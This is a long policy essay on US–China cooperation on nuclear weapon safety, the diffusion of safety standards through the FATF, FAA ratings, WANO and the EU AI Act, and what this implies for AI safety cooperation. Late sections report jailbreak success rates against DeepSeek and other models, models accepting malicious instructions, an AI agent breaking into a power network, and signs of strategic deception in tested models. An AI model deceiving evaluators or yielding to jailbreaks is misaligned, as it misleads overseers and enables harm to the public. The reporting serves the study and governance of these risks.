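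The refusal may not have kept the technology from China. In 1994 Hecker and his colleagues suspected that Russia had already helped the Chinese with locks. Pakistan later said it had developed its own. A rival can therefore become safer without American help, although doing so may take longer and the United States will know less about the result.

Ding's explanation is still plausible, because it fits what engineers need to learn. But we can't tell from the cases how much of Russia's success came from contact and how much from Washington's fear of Russian collapse.

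### How American and Chinese weapons scientists met

The contacts began in July 1978, when 12 Chinese scientists toured American laboratories and spent two days at Los Alamos. One of them, Yang Fujia, gave a talk on using X-rays to study a 2,500-year-old Chinese sword. He had worked in the same research group in Copenhagen as a Los Alamos physicist, Ray Nix, and the two had kept in touch. Yang also had close ties to China's weapons programme, which few people knew about even in China.

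Yang arranged for Agnew to visit the Lop Nur test site, where Agnew walked through the tunnels and took home pieces of rock for Los Alamos to analyse. The samples could help the United States measure Chinese tests from a distance, much as the Joint Verification Experiment later helped it measure Soviet ones.

In 1984, after China joined the International Atomic Energy Agency, American laboratories began teaching Chinese specialists how to measure and track nuclear material. By July 1994, five Chinese scientists had finished long stays at the laboratories. They and their colleagues then set up the accounting systems for China's first two nuclear power stations.

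Both countries used the visits to learn about each other's weapons. Yang brought Yu Min, the father of China's hydrogen bomb, to Los Alamos in 1988. Five Americans visited Lop Nur and other weapons sites in 1990, and three of them worked on foreign intelligence. According to Hecker, the Chinese knew that only two of the five were ordinary weapons scientists and still gave the group extraordinary access.

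A formal programme began after the State Department approved it in July 1994. Hecker visited China's main weapons laboratory, in Mianyang, that October. His hosts were candid about many things but didn't mention that their colleagues were carrying out a nuclear test that week.

Hecker wanted to begin with ordinary science, which he thought was the best way to build trust, and to include the safety of nuclear weapons. Los Alamos had concluded that Chinese warheads probably lacked "one-point safety", which means that an accident that sets off a warhead's conventional explosive at one point can't cause a significant nuclear explosion. But Washington limited the programme to preventing the spread of nuclear weapons and protecting nuclear material. This excluded weapon safety, where American help might have prevented the worst accidents, presumably because it was the subject closest to weapon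 design.

The programme held five major workshops in its first two years. In the summer of 1998 it showed Chinese officials a complete system for protecting nuclear material at a civilian institute in Beijing. Such a system uses locks and alarms to keep thieves out, and weighing and record-keeping to show whether any material is missing.

### How the exchanges ended

In 1995 a Chinese man walked into a CIA office in Taiwan with evidence that China had detailed information about the W88, an advanced American warhead carried on submarines. Three years later, a US House committee chaired by Christopher Cox began investigating whether American companies had given China missile technology. In October 1998 it expanded the investigation to include Chinese spying at American nuclear laboratories.

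The committee finished its secret report in January 1999 and concluded that China had stolen information on the most advanced American nuclear weapons. In March the New York Times reported a breach at Los Alamos, and two days later the government announced that it had fired Wen Ho Lee, a scientist there. Prosecutors never charged Lee with spying. He spent months in solitary confinement before pleading guilty to one count of mishandling restricted information, and the judge apologised to him. The newspaper later admitted that its coverage had fallen short of its standards.

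A panel led by Admiral David Jeremiah reviewed the damage for the head of American intelligence. It found that China had obtained secrets by spying and that these secrets had probably sped up its weapons work. The panel thought China had more likely used them to inform its own designs than to copy American warheads. It also asked for a separate assessment of the scientific contacts, which it thought might help with safety and with preventing the spread of weapons.

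These findings don't show that the formal exchange programme leaked the W88 information, because the evidence reached the CIA in 1995 and the programme's workshops began in 1996. Earlier visits are harder to rule out as the source, though Hecker writes that nobody has proved the accusations of Chinese spying at Los Alamos. He ran the laboratory for most of the relevant years, so he has an interest in the matter.

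*Technical Cooperation on Nuclear Risk Reduction with China* (Brandt and Hecker, 2023) reports that the Cox committee accused China of using the programme between its weapons institutes and American laboratories to gather intelligence. The institutes then stopped working with the laboratories. American officials and members of Congress were also discouraging contact.

### What survived

In January 2004, Hu Side, a former head of the Chinese weapons laboratory, told Hecker that he wanted to resume the exchanges. But the general in charge of China's weapons research asked for a letter from the US government saying that the earlier cooperation had been legal and mutually beneficial. Hu explained that the Cox report had hurt the Chinese scientists personally. Many people in China believed it, and even relatives of some leading scientists seemed to think the scientists had stolen their best work.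 American officials could agree on "legal" but not on "beneficial", and the United States never sent a letter that met the general's terms.

Civilian cooperation went further. Before the 2008 Beijing Olympics, the two countries improved security at 11 facilities with radioactive material. A jointly planned training centre for nuclear security opened near Beijing in 2016. Hecker found lax or missing safety and security practices when he first visited China's civilian nuclear institute in 1994, and he saw them improve dramatically over some 40 trips.

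Hecker believes that cooperation greatly improved protection at all Chinese nuclear sites, because the weapons laboratory could learn from the civilian institute. But he says the Americans don't know how far the military side adopted these practices, since they lost direct contact with it.

Stanford University found another way to work with Chinese weapons experts. Between 2014 and 2019 it held six workshops in Beijing that focused on threats and how to respond to them. In one, young specialists from both countries devised ways for terrorists to attack an imaginary city with radioactive material. In the next, they tested different arrangements of radiation detectors against those attacks. Brandt and Hecker explain that China could already build whatever equipment it wanted, so it was more useful to discuss what the equipment had to do than how to design it. This approach also avoided most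 of the worry about giving away technology.

The pandemic stopped the Stanford programme in 2020. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI, 2026), an American non-profit, rivalry had derailed official work on nuclear security by July 2026. Experts from the two countries still met that month at the training centre near Beijing. Thorpe, writing on NTI's website, presents these unofficial talks as evidence that the two sides still have plenty to agree on, but NTI helps to organise the talks and so has an interest in that conclusion.

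### What China learned

Even exchanges that protect every secret can strengthen a rival. Hecker thinks the Chinese wanted to learn how American laboratories worked more than facts about particular weapons. They saw how the Americans combined basic research with weapons work and checked computer models against experiments. Scientists who had studied or worked in the United States took home the same habits. This knowledge stays useful after facts about a particular warhead are out of date, because an institution that knows how to do good research can keep making discoveries.

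China has since rebuilt its weapons laboratory along American lines. It also opened a graduate school there, partly so that older scientists could pass on tacit knowledge now that China no longer tests its weapons. The school had 1,266 students at the end of 2021. Hecker estimates that China has perhaps 600 warheads, up from a few hundred.

It's hard to say how much of this came from the exchanges. The American method of maintaining warheads without testing them was widely described in open publications, and thousands of Chinese students attended American universities. Russian weapons institutes also worked with China from 1992 until at least 2020. Hecker found that this cooperation mostly concerned science relevant to weapons, with little on safety or protecting material. So when the American exchanges ended, China lost a partner that had pressed it on safety, while its work with Russia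 on weapons science continued.

The technology that makes weapons safer can also be hard to separate from the technology that makes them stronger. China's last nuclear tests, in the 1990s, helped it develop warheads that were smaller and lighter as well as safer. A reliable lock on its weapons might make a government more willing to give them to more military units, since it would worry less about losing control of them.

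### Four risks and four kinds of AI research

AI has the same overlap. For example, training a model on people's ratings of its answers teaches it to refuse harmful requests but also makes it more useful. An army can also use a model in more places if the model makes fewer dangerous mistakes.

Bucknall and colleagues examined which technical subjects rivals could work on together with the least danger. They considered four risks. Joint research might make AI more capable everywhere, or it might help the rival more than it helps the state that shares. It might reveal secrets about something other than AI, such as weak points in a country's power grid. And a partner might use its access to do harm, for instance by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

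| Area of research | Why sharing could be fairly safe | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Verification methods | They check claims that a state has already made | Designing them may expose details of chips or data centres |
| Shared protocols | They write down what both sides already know | Each side may push for rules that favour its own companies |
| Infrastructure, such as shared computers and software | General testing software gives little away | A partner may tamper with it or use it for other work |
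| Evaluations | Tests for false or biased answers need no secrets | Tests for weapons skills may reveal secrets or help to improve a model |

Bucknall and colleagues favour verification methods and protocols. A developer doesn't have to explain how to build a better model to prove how much computing went into an existing one. Designing these methods may still require detailed knowledge of the hardware, and one side could build in a secret way to fake compliance. The paper suggests developing verification tools in the open and paying outsiders to find flaws in them. This openness might have helped settle Pakistan's worry about a hidden off switch, but the Americans could hardly have published the design of an advanced nuclear lock.

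Protocols are agreed procedures, such as how to report an incident or what a company's safety framework should contain. Because they set out existing knowledge, they carry little risk of leaks, but the two sides may not learn much from them. They are useful mainly because they get both countries to do something the same way, like agreeing which side of the road to drive on.

Bucknall and colleagues compare only the risks of each area and leave the benefits for later work, so the safest areas to share could be the least useful. The paper finds some low-risk work in the other two areas and doesn't advise governments to avoid them.

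### A form for reporting incidents

Suppose the United States and China agree on a form for the incident channel. It gives the time and the affected network, and then asks three questions:

- Which of four kinds of incident was it?
- How serious was it, on a scale of three?
- Is the AI agent still active?

For any given time and network, there are only 24 ways to fill in the form (4 × 3 × 2), so it can't reveal much about how the model works. If an American AI agent broke into a Chinese power company, Chinese officials could still learn from the form where to look and whether they had to hurry.

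The form would reveal that an American agent was able to break into that network, but China could probably find that out by examining its own computers. After 50 reports, Chinese officials might also notice which kinds of task American agents handle badly. The two governments could limit how much they reveal by reporting only serious incidents.

It also leaves out the software flaw that the agent used. The power company needs to know the flaw to protect itself, but an American spy agency might want to keep it secret for later use. Deciding whether to share the flaw would be harder than designing the form. One compromise would be to send the warning immediately and disclose the flaw once American companies had repaired it in their own systems.

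Bucknall and colleagues point out that countries also need rules on who receives which details and how serious an incident must be before anyone has to report it. A shared form could fill a gap in public databases, which rely on news articles and miss incidents that companies keep quiet.

### A test for biological weapons knowledge

A test of whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon has questions that contain dangerous knowledge and show which steps experts consider most difficult. A developer who wanted a model with those skills could also use the scores as a guide.

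The most sensitive knowledge to share may be elicitation, the techniques testers use to get the best performance out of a model. Suppose American testers treat a score of 50% as dangerous. A model scores 30% when they just ask the questions, but 60% when they give it search tools and several attempts. If the Americans share only the questions, Chinese testers may measure 30% and conclude that the model is safe to release. Sharing the test would have made things worse by giving false reassurance.

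If the Americans share their elicitation techniques too, Chinese developers could use them to improve their models at other tasks. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of telling a model to "think step by step", which greatly improved performance on many tasks and which some developers later made a standard part of their systems. Good elicitation also probably involves tacit skill, such as noticing when a model has failed because of a badly connected tool. Sharing the test, like sharing an advanced nuclear lock, therefore requires the two sides to work closely together, which exposes more information.

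This is roughly why RAND suggested keeping testing methods out of the talks. But the two countries could share less than a full test. American officials could explain in general how they measure uplift, and each country could write its own questions. Both could also test the same open-weight model on harmless laboratory work to find out whether their testers were equally good at elicitation. If the Chinese team got 40% and the American team 65%, both would know that the Chinese safety tests were probably missing some of what models can do.

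China would still learn from that comparison that better techniques existed, and the Americans would have a better idea of how far to trust a Chinese report that a model was safe. To run secret tests on each other's models, the two teams would need confidential computing secure enough to protect weapons knowledge.

### How much is already public

Governments may not need to share most general safety methods, because researchers already publish them. Britain's AI Security Institute has released testing software that anyone can use, Inspect, and a Singaporean foundation has done the same with Moonshot. Leading developers publish their safety frameworks, and 17 Chinese companies signed safety commitments in 2024. The first International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI involved 30 countries, including the United States and China.

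Chinese and American researchers also write papers together. Bucknall and colleagues found that China overtook Britain in 2017 as the most common foreign partner of American AI safety researchers. Researchers can share some tacit knowledge through these partnerships without any agreement between governments. The partnerships are a small part of the field, though, since most American papers on AI safety have no foreign co-authors.

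Publication is politically easier than an official exchange because nobody has to certify that it benefited both sides. McNaughton's 1962 speech worked in much the same way. But terrorists can also read a publication, so it has to leave out the most dangerous details. Readers also need skilled people and equipment to make use of it. In the 1990s, China could read about how the United States maintained its warheads, but it spent two decades building the laboratories and training the staff to do something similar.

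A safety method isn't worth sharing just because the rival will discover it anyway, though people sometimes defend sharing on those grounds. Suppose a method would cut the yearly chance of a Chinese AI accident from 2% to 1%, and that such an accident would cost the United States $500 billion. Sharing the method is then worth $5 billion a year to the Americans. If it would also help Chinese developers in ways that Washington counts as a loss of $3 billion a year, sharing is worthwhile. If Chinese researchers would discover the method themselves in two years, both the benefit and the loss last only two years, so the decision matters less, but sharing is still worthwhile. If Washington counted the loss as $7 billion a year, sharing wouldn't be worthwhile, even if Chinese researchers would discover the method in two years.

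The case for official sharing is strongest for information that isn't published. Companies leave many incidents unpublished, and a developer in Shanghai who can download Inspect still can't look up what American testers found when they tried to make the newest models misbehave.

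## Do states adopt standards that are imposed on them?

American testers could show their Chinese counterparts a better method, but Chinese regulators would still have to decide whether to require it. In their *Introduction* to a collection of studies on how free markets and democracy spread, Simmons, Dobbin and Garrett (2006) describe four ways one country's rules reach another. Imposition is a form of the first, coercion.

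| Route | Why a government adopts the rule | Evidence for this route |
|---|---|---|
| Coercion | Someone stronger makes refusal costly | The adopting countries depend on whoever is pressing them |
| Competition | It would otherwise lose exports or investment | It follows its closest trade rivals |
| Learning | Results elsewhere change its mind about what works | It follows countries where the rule has measurably succeeded |
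| Emulation | Countries or experts it respects think the rule is proper | It follows countries with a similar culture, whatever the results |

Two governments may also adopt the same rule independently because they face the same problem. The United States and China, for example, could both begin to require that AI models be tested for biological weapons skills without either influencing the other.

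The routes are hard to tell apart in practice. A government that accepts a loan from the International Monetary Fund (IMF) on condition that it changes a policy looks coerced, but as Simmons and colleagues note, some governments want the condition. Governments can also learn selectively. One study in the collection found that rich countries took notice of evidence that cutting public jobs helped their economies but heavily discounted evidence that larger public sectors helped. And governments that emulate others may ratify a treaty without changing their policies. Many poor countries ratified international treaties on welfare rights, but ratification led to more welfare spending only in developed countries.

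### The money-laundering lists

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) sets standards against money laundering and the financing of terrorism. The G7 group of rich democracies founded it in 1989, and it has 39 members. Its recommendations are not legally binding, but since February 2010 it has published lists of countries that don't meet them. It asks for no sanctions against most of the listed countries.

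Morse (2019), in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing*, argues that the penalty for being blacklisted comes from banks. Regulators fine banks that fail to check risky customers, so banks check payments to and from a blacklisted country more closely. Those payments become slower and more expensive, and local banks start to lobby their government for stricter laws.

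Morse tested this on laws that make it a crime to finance terrorists. About 20 countries had strong laws in 2009, and more than 100 did six years later. In a talk published by the UCLA Burkle Center, she compared countries the FATF had listed with countries it had not. After 60 months, almost all the listed countries had a strong law, but only about 25% of the others did. Germany and Brazil, which the FATF had not listed, moved more slowly than some countries on the list.

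The FATF listed the countries with the weakest rules. In 2009 none of them had a strong law on terrorist financing, while about 20% of the never-listed countries did. The listed countries later overtook the rest, which is hard to explain unless listing made a difference. But the FATF also told each listed country what to fix and removed it from the list once it had done so, so clear instructions may have helped along with the penalty of being listed.

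Case-Ruchala and Nance (2021), in *FATF Blacklists Don't Work the Way You Think They Do*, question whether markets punish listed countries. Morse's figures imply that listing cut lending by foreign banks by about 14%, but that calculation covered only ten countries because of missing data. In a sample of 47 listed countries and 88 others, the drop is less than 3% and could be due to chance. Separate data, however, suggest that listed countries receive up to 10% fewer payments between banks. Banks can already consult dozens of other lists and buy information about individual customers, so one more list may not change many of their decisions.

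Governments may therefore have passed laws to avoid a punishment that was smaller than they thought. A threat that works by reputation takes little effort to make, but it would probably stop working if a few countries ignored it and came to no harm.

### Laws without much effect

Passing a law is also easier than enforcing it. *Estimating Money Laundering's Costs* (Nershi 2024) reports that 96% of countries comply or largely comply with the FATF's requirement to criminalize money laundering. Yet leaked documents showed that Swiss bankers at HSBC had helped clients hide €180.6 billion from tax authorities, and that banks and law firms around the world had routinely broken the rules.

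International standards require firms that set up companies for clients to identify the real owners. To test compliance, the political scientist Jason Sharman and his colleagues Michael Findley and Daniel Nielson posed as consultants and emailed about 3,700 of these firms in 182 countries. Nearly half of the replies included no request for proper identification, and firms in rich countries such as the United States complied less often than firms in tax havens. Sharman had earlier studied Barbados, Mauritius and Vanuatu, where fear of being blacklisted was a major reason for adopting the rules and the benefits were hard to find.

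Suppose a law would cost a country $10 million to pass and $200 million to enforce, and having no law would bring a $100 million penalty. Passing the law is cheaper than going without it. If failing to enforce it brings the same penalty, but inspectors would notice only half the time, the expected penalty is $50 million, which is still much less than the cost of enforcement. An AI standard that required only a published safety policy would have the same weakness.

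The FATF now tries to judge how effective laws are, but experts disagree about how to measure this. Morse said that countries with comprehensive laws on terrorist financing later had fewer attacks, but cautioned that this doesn't prove the laws were the cause. Countries worried enough to pass such laws are probably also taking other measures against terrorism.

Imposing the standards also harmed people who had nothing to do with crime. Some banks stopped serving small, poor countries because checking customers there cost more than the business was worth. For a time, no international bank was willing to work in Vanuatu or Nauru.

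### Russia, China and the United States on money laundering

Russia is the only country with a claim to be a great power that the FATF has listed. The FATF put it on an earlier version of its blacklist in June 2000, after American and European authorities investigated whether IMF loans to Russia were being laundered through the Bank of New York. The Jamestown Foundation's *Russia and the FATF Blacklist* describes many steps that Russia took to comply over the next two years. Russia came off the list in 2002 and became a member in 2003. It had nuclear weapons at the time, but it had defaulted on its debts in 1998 and needed foreign banks.

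The FATF suspended Russia's membership in February 2023, a year after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. In October 2025 Russia was still on neither the blacklist nor the milder grey list, according to Interfax (2025). This is probably partly because the FATF decides by consensus and its members include China and India.

The United States has been on neither FATF list, although FATF reviewers gave it their lowest rating in 2016 for failing to find out who really owned American companies. A law passed in 2021 required companies to report their owners, and the FATF raised the rating in 2024. In March 2025 the US Treasury exempted American companies from the requirement. China also got low ratings on company ownership in 2019 and strengthened its anti-money-laundering law in 2024. Both governments moved towards the standard without being listed, but the United States moved away from it when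 its priorities changed.

### Ratings for aviation regulators

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has rated other countries' aviation regulators since 1992. According to the FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program*, it assesses whether a country can oversee its airlines properly, not how safe each airline is. The FAA uses standards set by the International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency. The FAA's *IASA Results Definitions* lists two ratings, Category 1 for regulators that meet the standards and Category 2 for those that don't.

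Airlines from a Category 2 country can keep their existing flights to the United States but can't add new ones, and American airlines can't sell seats on those flights under their own flight numbers. Around 2024, 78 countries were in Category 1 and five were in Category 2, according to Broderick's *FAA Eyes Changes To Foreign Civil Aviation Authority Audit Program*. The FAA rates only countries whose airlines fly to the United States, have applied to do so, or share flights with American partners. The count therefore leaves out countries with nothing to lose from a poor rating, so it doesn't show that compliance is nearly universal.

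According to Huttler, Mullick and colleagues at the law firm Pillsbury, the FAA downgraded India's safety rating on 31 January 2014, after years of consultations. The Indian cabinet had approved 75 more full-time inspectors eleven days earlier, and India regained Category 1 in April 2015. The Flight Safety Foundation's *Safety News in Brief* reports that Costa Rica also recovered its rating after a downgrade in May 2019. Mexico lost Category 1 in 2010, regained it within months and lost it again in 2021. OPSGROUP, an association for flight operations staff, expected the second downgrade to hurt Mexican airlines badly.

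These cases lack a comparison group like Morse's, but the order of events in India suggests that the threat mattered. Mexico's relapse suggests that a regulator can fall out of compliance again once the pressure ends.

The FAA's safety ratings have put little pressure on great powers. When the FAA downgraded Russia in April 2022, it noted that no airline was flying a regular schedule between Russia and the United States, so there was no scheduled service left to restrict. China is in Category 1, which carries no restrictions.

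The United States has also followed other regulators when it faced no formal penalty for refusing. In March 2019, a Boeing 737 MAX crashed, the second in five months. China grounded the model on 11 March, and many other countries followed. The FAA at first let it keep flying, then grounded it on 13 March, citing new evidence. The reversal could reflect learning, but being almost alone had also become embarrassing for the FAA.

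### Peer reviews after Chernobyl

Nuclear plant operators founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) in Moscow in 1989, three years after the Chernobyl disaster. Soviet and Western operators joined during the Cold War. Experts from other operators visit a plant for two or three weeks, watch the staff at work and compare what they see with best practice elsewhere. The plant's managers then get a confidential report.

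The World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) relies on operators' embarrassment in front of their peers, because it can't close plants or issue fines. Jeffrey Ding, who has studied transfers of nuclear weapon safety technology, told Schmidt Sciences that a badly run plant will submit its data more willingly if only other operators see it. He thinks private shaming works better than public shaming in some dangerous industries. Operators have a reason to help the weakest among them, because one accident damages the reputation of all.

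The rate of unplanned automatic shutdowns, a common sign of trouble at a reactor, fell by more than half worldwide during the 1990s. Peer reviews probably contributed, but equipment and national regulation also improved in those years, and there is no comparison group of similar plants that stayed outside WANO.

WANO's reviewers also paid little attention to whether a plant's design could survive a tsunami, concentrating instead on how staff ran the plant. The owner of the Fukushima plant in Japan was a member when a tsunami wrecked the plant in March 2011. That October the members met in Shenzhen and agreed to widen the reviews and hold them every four years instead of every six.

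AI developers could set up an arrangement like the nuclear operators' without a treaty, and a serious accident at one company would probably hurt them all. They would find it harder to maintain, because they compete for customers more directly than most power stations do. Airlines also compete, though, and they exchange information about incidents.

### How China became good at safety

Ding started his research because China's safety record in aviation and nuclear power puzzled him. Experts often expect a country without a free press or independent courts to hide accidents and repeat them. Two Chinese airline crashes in 1992 killed about 250 people, but Chinese airlines had no fatal passenger crash between August 2010 and March 2022. Ding said the FAA pointed to China as a model when it was trying to help India improve.

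Foreign pressure can explain only part of this. Chinese airlines wanted to fly to the United States, but so did Indian ones, and the FAA rated both countries under the same system. Foreign training also helped. American regulators worked with their Chinese counterparts, Boeing trained Chinese pilots and mechanics, and China modelled many of its aviation rules on American ones. Boeing gained from every improvement because it had aircraft to sell.

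Chinese regulators also changed the reporting standard they borrowed. In the United States, pilots and technicians can report a mistake with some protection from punishment, but Chinese staff were afraid to report. According to Ding's early interviews, Chinese regulators responded by punishing people more for staying silent. This suggests a country can adopt a standard for reporting without adopting the culture that produced it.

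In nuclear power, training probably mattered most at the beginning. In a history of US–China nuclear cooperation for The Foreign Service Journal, Pan writes that in 1981 the United States began helping China build its civilian safety regulation almost from scratch. By the late 1980s Chinese specialists were spending months or years at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission and American laboratories. They later took senior posts and put American practices into effect.

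Domestic interests became more important as the industry grew. Five days after the Fukushima accident began, China stopped approving new reactors and ordered a review of its plants. It didn't resume normal approvals until October 2012. Nobody abroad forced China to do this, and the pause delayed an industry that Beijing badly wanted to expand. Chinese officials report that no event at a Chinese nuclear power plant has reached level 2 on the seven-level international scale. The United States restricted civilian nuclear trade with China in 2018, and safety has not obviously declined since.

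Evidence about China's aviation and nuclear safety depends partly on what China discloses. In 2021, damaged fuel rods leaked gas into the cooling water of a reactor at Taishan. The French company EDF, a part-owner, said it would have shut the reactor down under its procedures in France, but the Chinese operator kept it running for about another week. Two years after a China Eastern airliner crashed in March 2022, killing 132 people, investigators had not published a final report. China seems to have adopted foreign practices for operating aircraft and reactors more fully than foreign practices for telling the public about failures.

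### When pressure on China did work

American pressure succeeded most clearly with China on export controls. In 1996 the United States learned that a Chinese state company had sold ring magnets, parts for machines that enrich uranium, to Pakistan. As Pan describes, the United States insisted that China adopt stronger controls on nuclear exports before American companies could sell it nuclear technology. American experts then advised China on the regulations and offered training in enforcing them.

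China built the system and kept it. The United States imposed it by withholding trade until China complied, but China could expect reactors in return, and American specialists helped it do so. The case supports imposing AI standards more than the FATF's experience with great powers does.

The United States taught China to run an effective export control system but could not choose what China would later restrict. China now uses the same kind of controls to threaten the United States over rare earths.

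### The EU AI Act and the Brussels effect

The European Union hopes to spread its rules through its market, without threatening other governments. The legal scholar Anu Bradford named this the "Brussels effect" in 2012. A company that wants European customers has to follow EU rules in Europe. If running two versions of a product is expensive, the company may follow those rules everywhere, and then it has a reason to ask its own government to hold competitors to them too. In Simmons and colleagues' terms, this mixes coercion with competition.

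Suppose a developer earns $400 million a year in the EU. Following the EU's rules worldwide would cost it $100 million, and making a separate European version would cost $60 million. It would make the separate version, and users elsewhere would gain nothing. If the separate version cost $150 million, the developer would follow the EU's rules everywhere.

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, began to apply in August 2025. Developers must document how they made a model, publish a summary of its training data and have a policy for obeying copyright law. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer of such a model must also reduce serious risks, protect the model against theft, report serious incidents and test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave. Since August 2026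 the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

The delays affect a different part of the Act, the rules on high-risk uses such as screening job applicants. Those rules were due to take effect in August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027, or August 2028 for AI inside products such as medical devices. Negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed on those two dates in May 2026. The duties to test the most powerful models stayed in place.

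Companies can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act by following a voluntary code of practice. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI were on the first list of signatories in August 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, Meta refused, and no Chinese developer was on the list. The code commits signatories to send the EU's AI Office a report on a powerful model's risks before they release the model in Europe.

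The EU duty is new, but the EU can't take credit for most of the testing behind it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all published safety frameworks before the EU's code existed, and the code drew on what leading companies were already doing. California passed a law in September 2025 that requires large developers to publish such frameworks. The reports to the AI Office are mostly confidential, so outsiders can't easily tell whether any has delayed a release.

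Some companies have treated Europe separately from other markets. Meta's licence for the image-reading versions of its Llama 3.2 model gave no rights to people and companies based in the EU. The Chinese company Tencent excluded the EU, Britain and South Korea from the licence for some of its Hunyuan models. But DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, promised Italy's competition authority clearer warnings that its chatbot can invent facts, and the authority then closed its case in January 2026. Italy had acted under consumer law, and a company can easily add a warning label in one country.

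The benefits of safety tests are harder to confine to one market. A developer that tests for the EU's AI Office whether a model can help build weapons, and then improves the model's training, also makes the model safer for Americans. The Brussels effect should therefore be strongest for changes to the model itself and weakest for filters and warnings that developers can switch on by country. The effect depends on the developer wanting to sell in Europe, and anyone can download an open-weight model from a developer that doesn't want to sell there.

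### Similar documents from China

Chinese authorities published the second version of their AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2025. *America and China Can Make AI Safer* (2026), an essay in Foreign Affairs, notes that the framework covers many of Silicon Valley's concerns, including AI that helps with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons and AI that copies itself beyond human control. The framework also covers the danger that misuse spreads more easily through open-weight models, which most Chinese developers release.

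The EU's code covers the same weapons and loss-of-control risks as the Chinese framework, along with hacking and harmful manipulation. The main difference is that the code's signatories must say in advance what level of risk they would accept and show that a model stays within it. The Chinese framework is guidance that describes risks and suggests responses, without setting a level at which a developer has to stop.

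In July 2025, Shanghai AI Lab, a state-backed research institution, and the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI released a framework that more closely resembles those of Western companies. It sets "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" that no model should cross. The lab used it to test 18 models from several countries for seven kinds of risk. It found that no model had crossed a red line, but it could not rule out that most had crossed the yellow line for biological and chemical risks. Some also showed signs of strategic deception. An update in February 2026 reassessed five of these risks, including hacking and self-replication, and proposed ways to reduce them. China's amended Cybersecurity Law, which took effect in January 2026, also includes a general commitment to monitor and assess AI risks.

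The similarity could come from learning, since the lab's researchers read the same papers as their American colleagues, from emulation, or from the two countries facing the same problem. China has changed its rules after foreign criticism before. In 2018 the scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the genes of newborn twins. Officials first praised and then punished him, and China later outlawed unauthorised editing of this kind. According to the Foreign Affairs essay, many of China's rules now match Western ones "at least on paper".

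### Different behaviour in tests

According to the essay, American government testers found that standard tricks for getting past safeguards drew harmful answers from DeepSeek's R1-0528 model, released in May 2025, 94% of the time, compared with 8% for similar American models. The DeepSeek model also accepted malicious instructions 12 times as often as the American models did.

That model came out before the new framework, but testers also found weak safeguards in two later models, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3. The testers used different methods, so we can't tell from their results whether Chinese models are improving. But the results show that a country can have a framework much like Western ones while its best-known models behave differently.

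Part of the gap may come from comparing closed models with open-weight ones. The American models in such comparisons are mostly closed, and their developers can add filters that check each question and answer. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can leave those filters out. A fairer test would try the same tricks on American and Chinese open-weight models.

Chinese developers have shown that they can train models to refuse. Under a technical standard that TC260 issued in 2024, developers should test a chatbot on a list of at least 500 questions it ought not to answer, and it should refuse at least 95% of them. The questions are mainly about politics and discrimination and don't try to trick the chatbot, so the figure isn't comparable with DeepSeek's 94%. Developers take the standard seriously because regulators can keep a chatbot off the Chinese market. China could add questions about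 pathogens and hacking to the test, as well as attempts to get past the safeguards, without signing an agreement with the United States.

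## How national leaders help or block agreement

China's regulators can add questions about pathogens and hacking to their chatbot test only if the country's leaders let them. Leaders sometimes refuse a standard that would make their country safer, because its costs come immediately and its benefits come later. Suppose a testing rule costs the economy $20 billion a year from the start and, from the fifth year, prevents accidents that would cost an average of $60 billion a year. Over ten years the country pays $200 billion and saves $360 billion. A president who leaves after four years has imposed $80 billion of costs before the rule has prevented any accidents.

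### Why a leader may refuse

Leaders talk most openly about the fear of falling behind. Baker and colleagues note that senior members of Congress from both parties have opposed prominent AI safety proposals. One warned that with overly aggressive rules, "we'll wind up ceding ground to China".

AI also matters to economic growth. The economist Jason Furman calculated that investment in computing equipment and software accounted for 92% of American growth in the first half of 2025. The figure exaggerates AI's share because the United States imports much of the equipment, and GDP calculations subtract imports. Still, a president who slowed data-centre construction would risk a visible downturn to prevent an accident that might never happen.

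Chinese leaders also want to keep the Communist Party in power. This gives them a reason to regulate chatbots strictly, since chatbots can spread political ideas the party dislikes. But the same goal makes them less likely to accept some kinds of verification, such as a whistleblower programme that would invite Chinese engineers to report on their own government to outsiders.

National prestige can also make agreement harder. The APEC summit in Shenzhen showcased China's leadership in AI, according to the Associated Press report *APEC serves as a backdrop for big power politics* (Castillo and Kurtenbach, 2026). Trump told the same summit that he was proud of America's position as the world leader in AI, the Turkish news agency Anadolu Ajansı reported in *Trump, Çin'deki APEC Zirvesi'nde yapay zekaya yönelik "küreselci düzenlemeye" karşı çıktı* (2026). A leader who has said this in public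 would find it awkward to announce a pause.

Leaders also have to deal with people at home who call restraint a weakness. In *Panda vs. Eagle*, Mark Brakel (2024) of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, names two Chinese opponents of restraint: Zhu Songchun, who directs a state-backed programme to develop AGI, and Yin Hejun, the science minister. On the other side, Andrew Yao, the only Chinese winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, had warned that reckless development could threaten humanity. Xi sent Yao a letter of praise in June 2024, and Brakel thought the cautious side was winning. Four months after Brakel's paper, the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model, whose success probably strengthened the case for speed.

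### What only leaders can start

Scientists can compare test methods without help from national leaders. But when an agreement exposes a country to real risk, its leader has to accept that risk for the whole government and overrule the officials who object.

In September 1977, Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, sent a confidant to Morocco for a secret meeting with Israel's foreign minister, Moshe Dayan. Two months later Sadat flew to Jerusalem and addressed the Israeli parliament, although the two countries had fought a war four years earlier. Because he was president, his visit committed Egypt in a way that an ambassador's visit would not have. *To Agree or Not to Agree* (Goldfien, 2025) recounts that several of Sadat's foreign ministers and other senior aides resigned during the peace process, and that he carried on as his own foreign minister.

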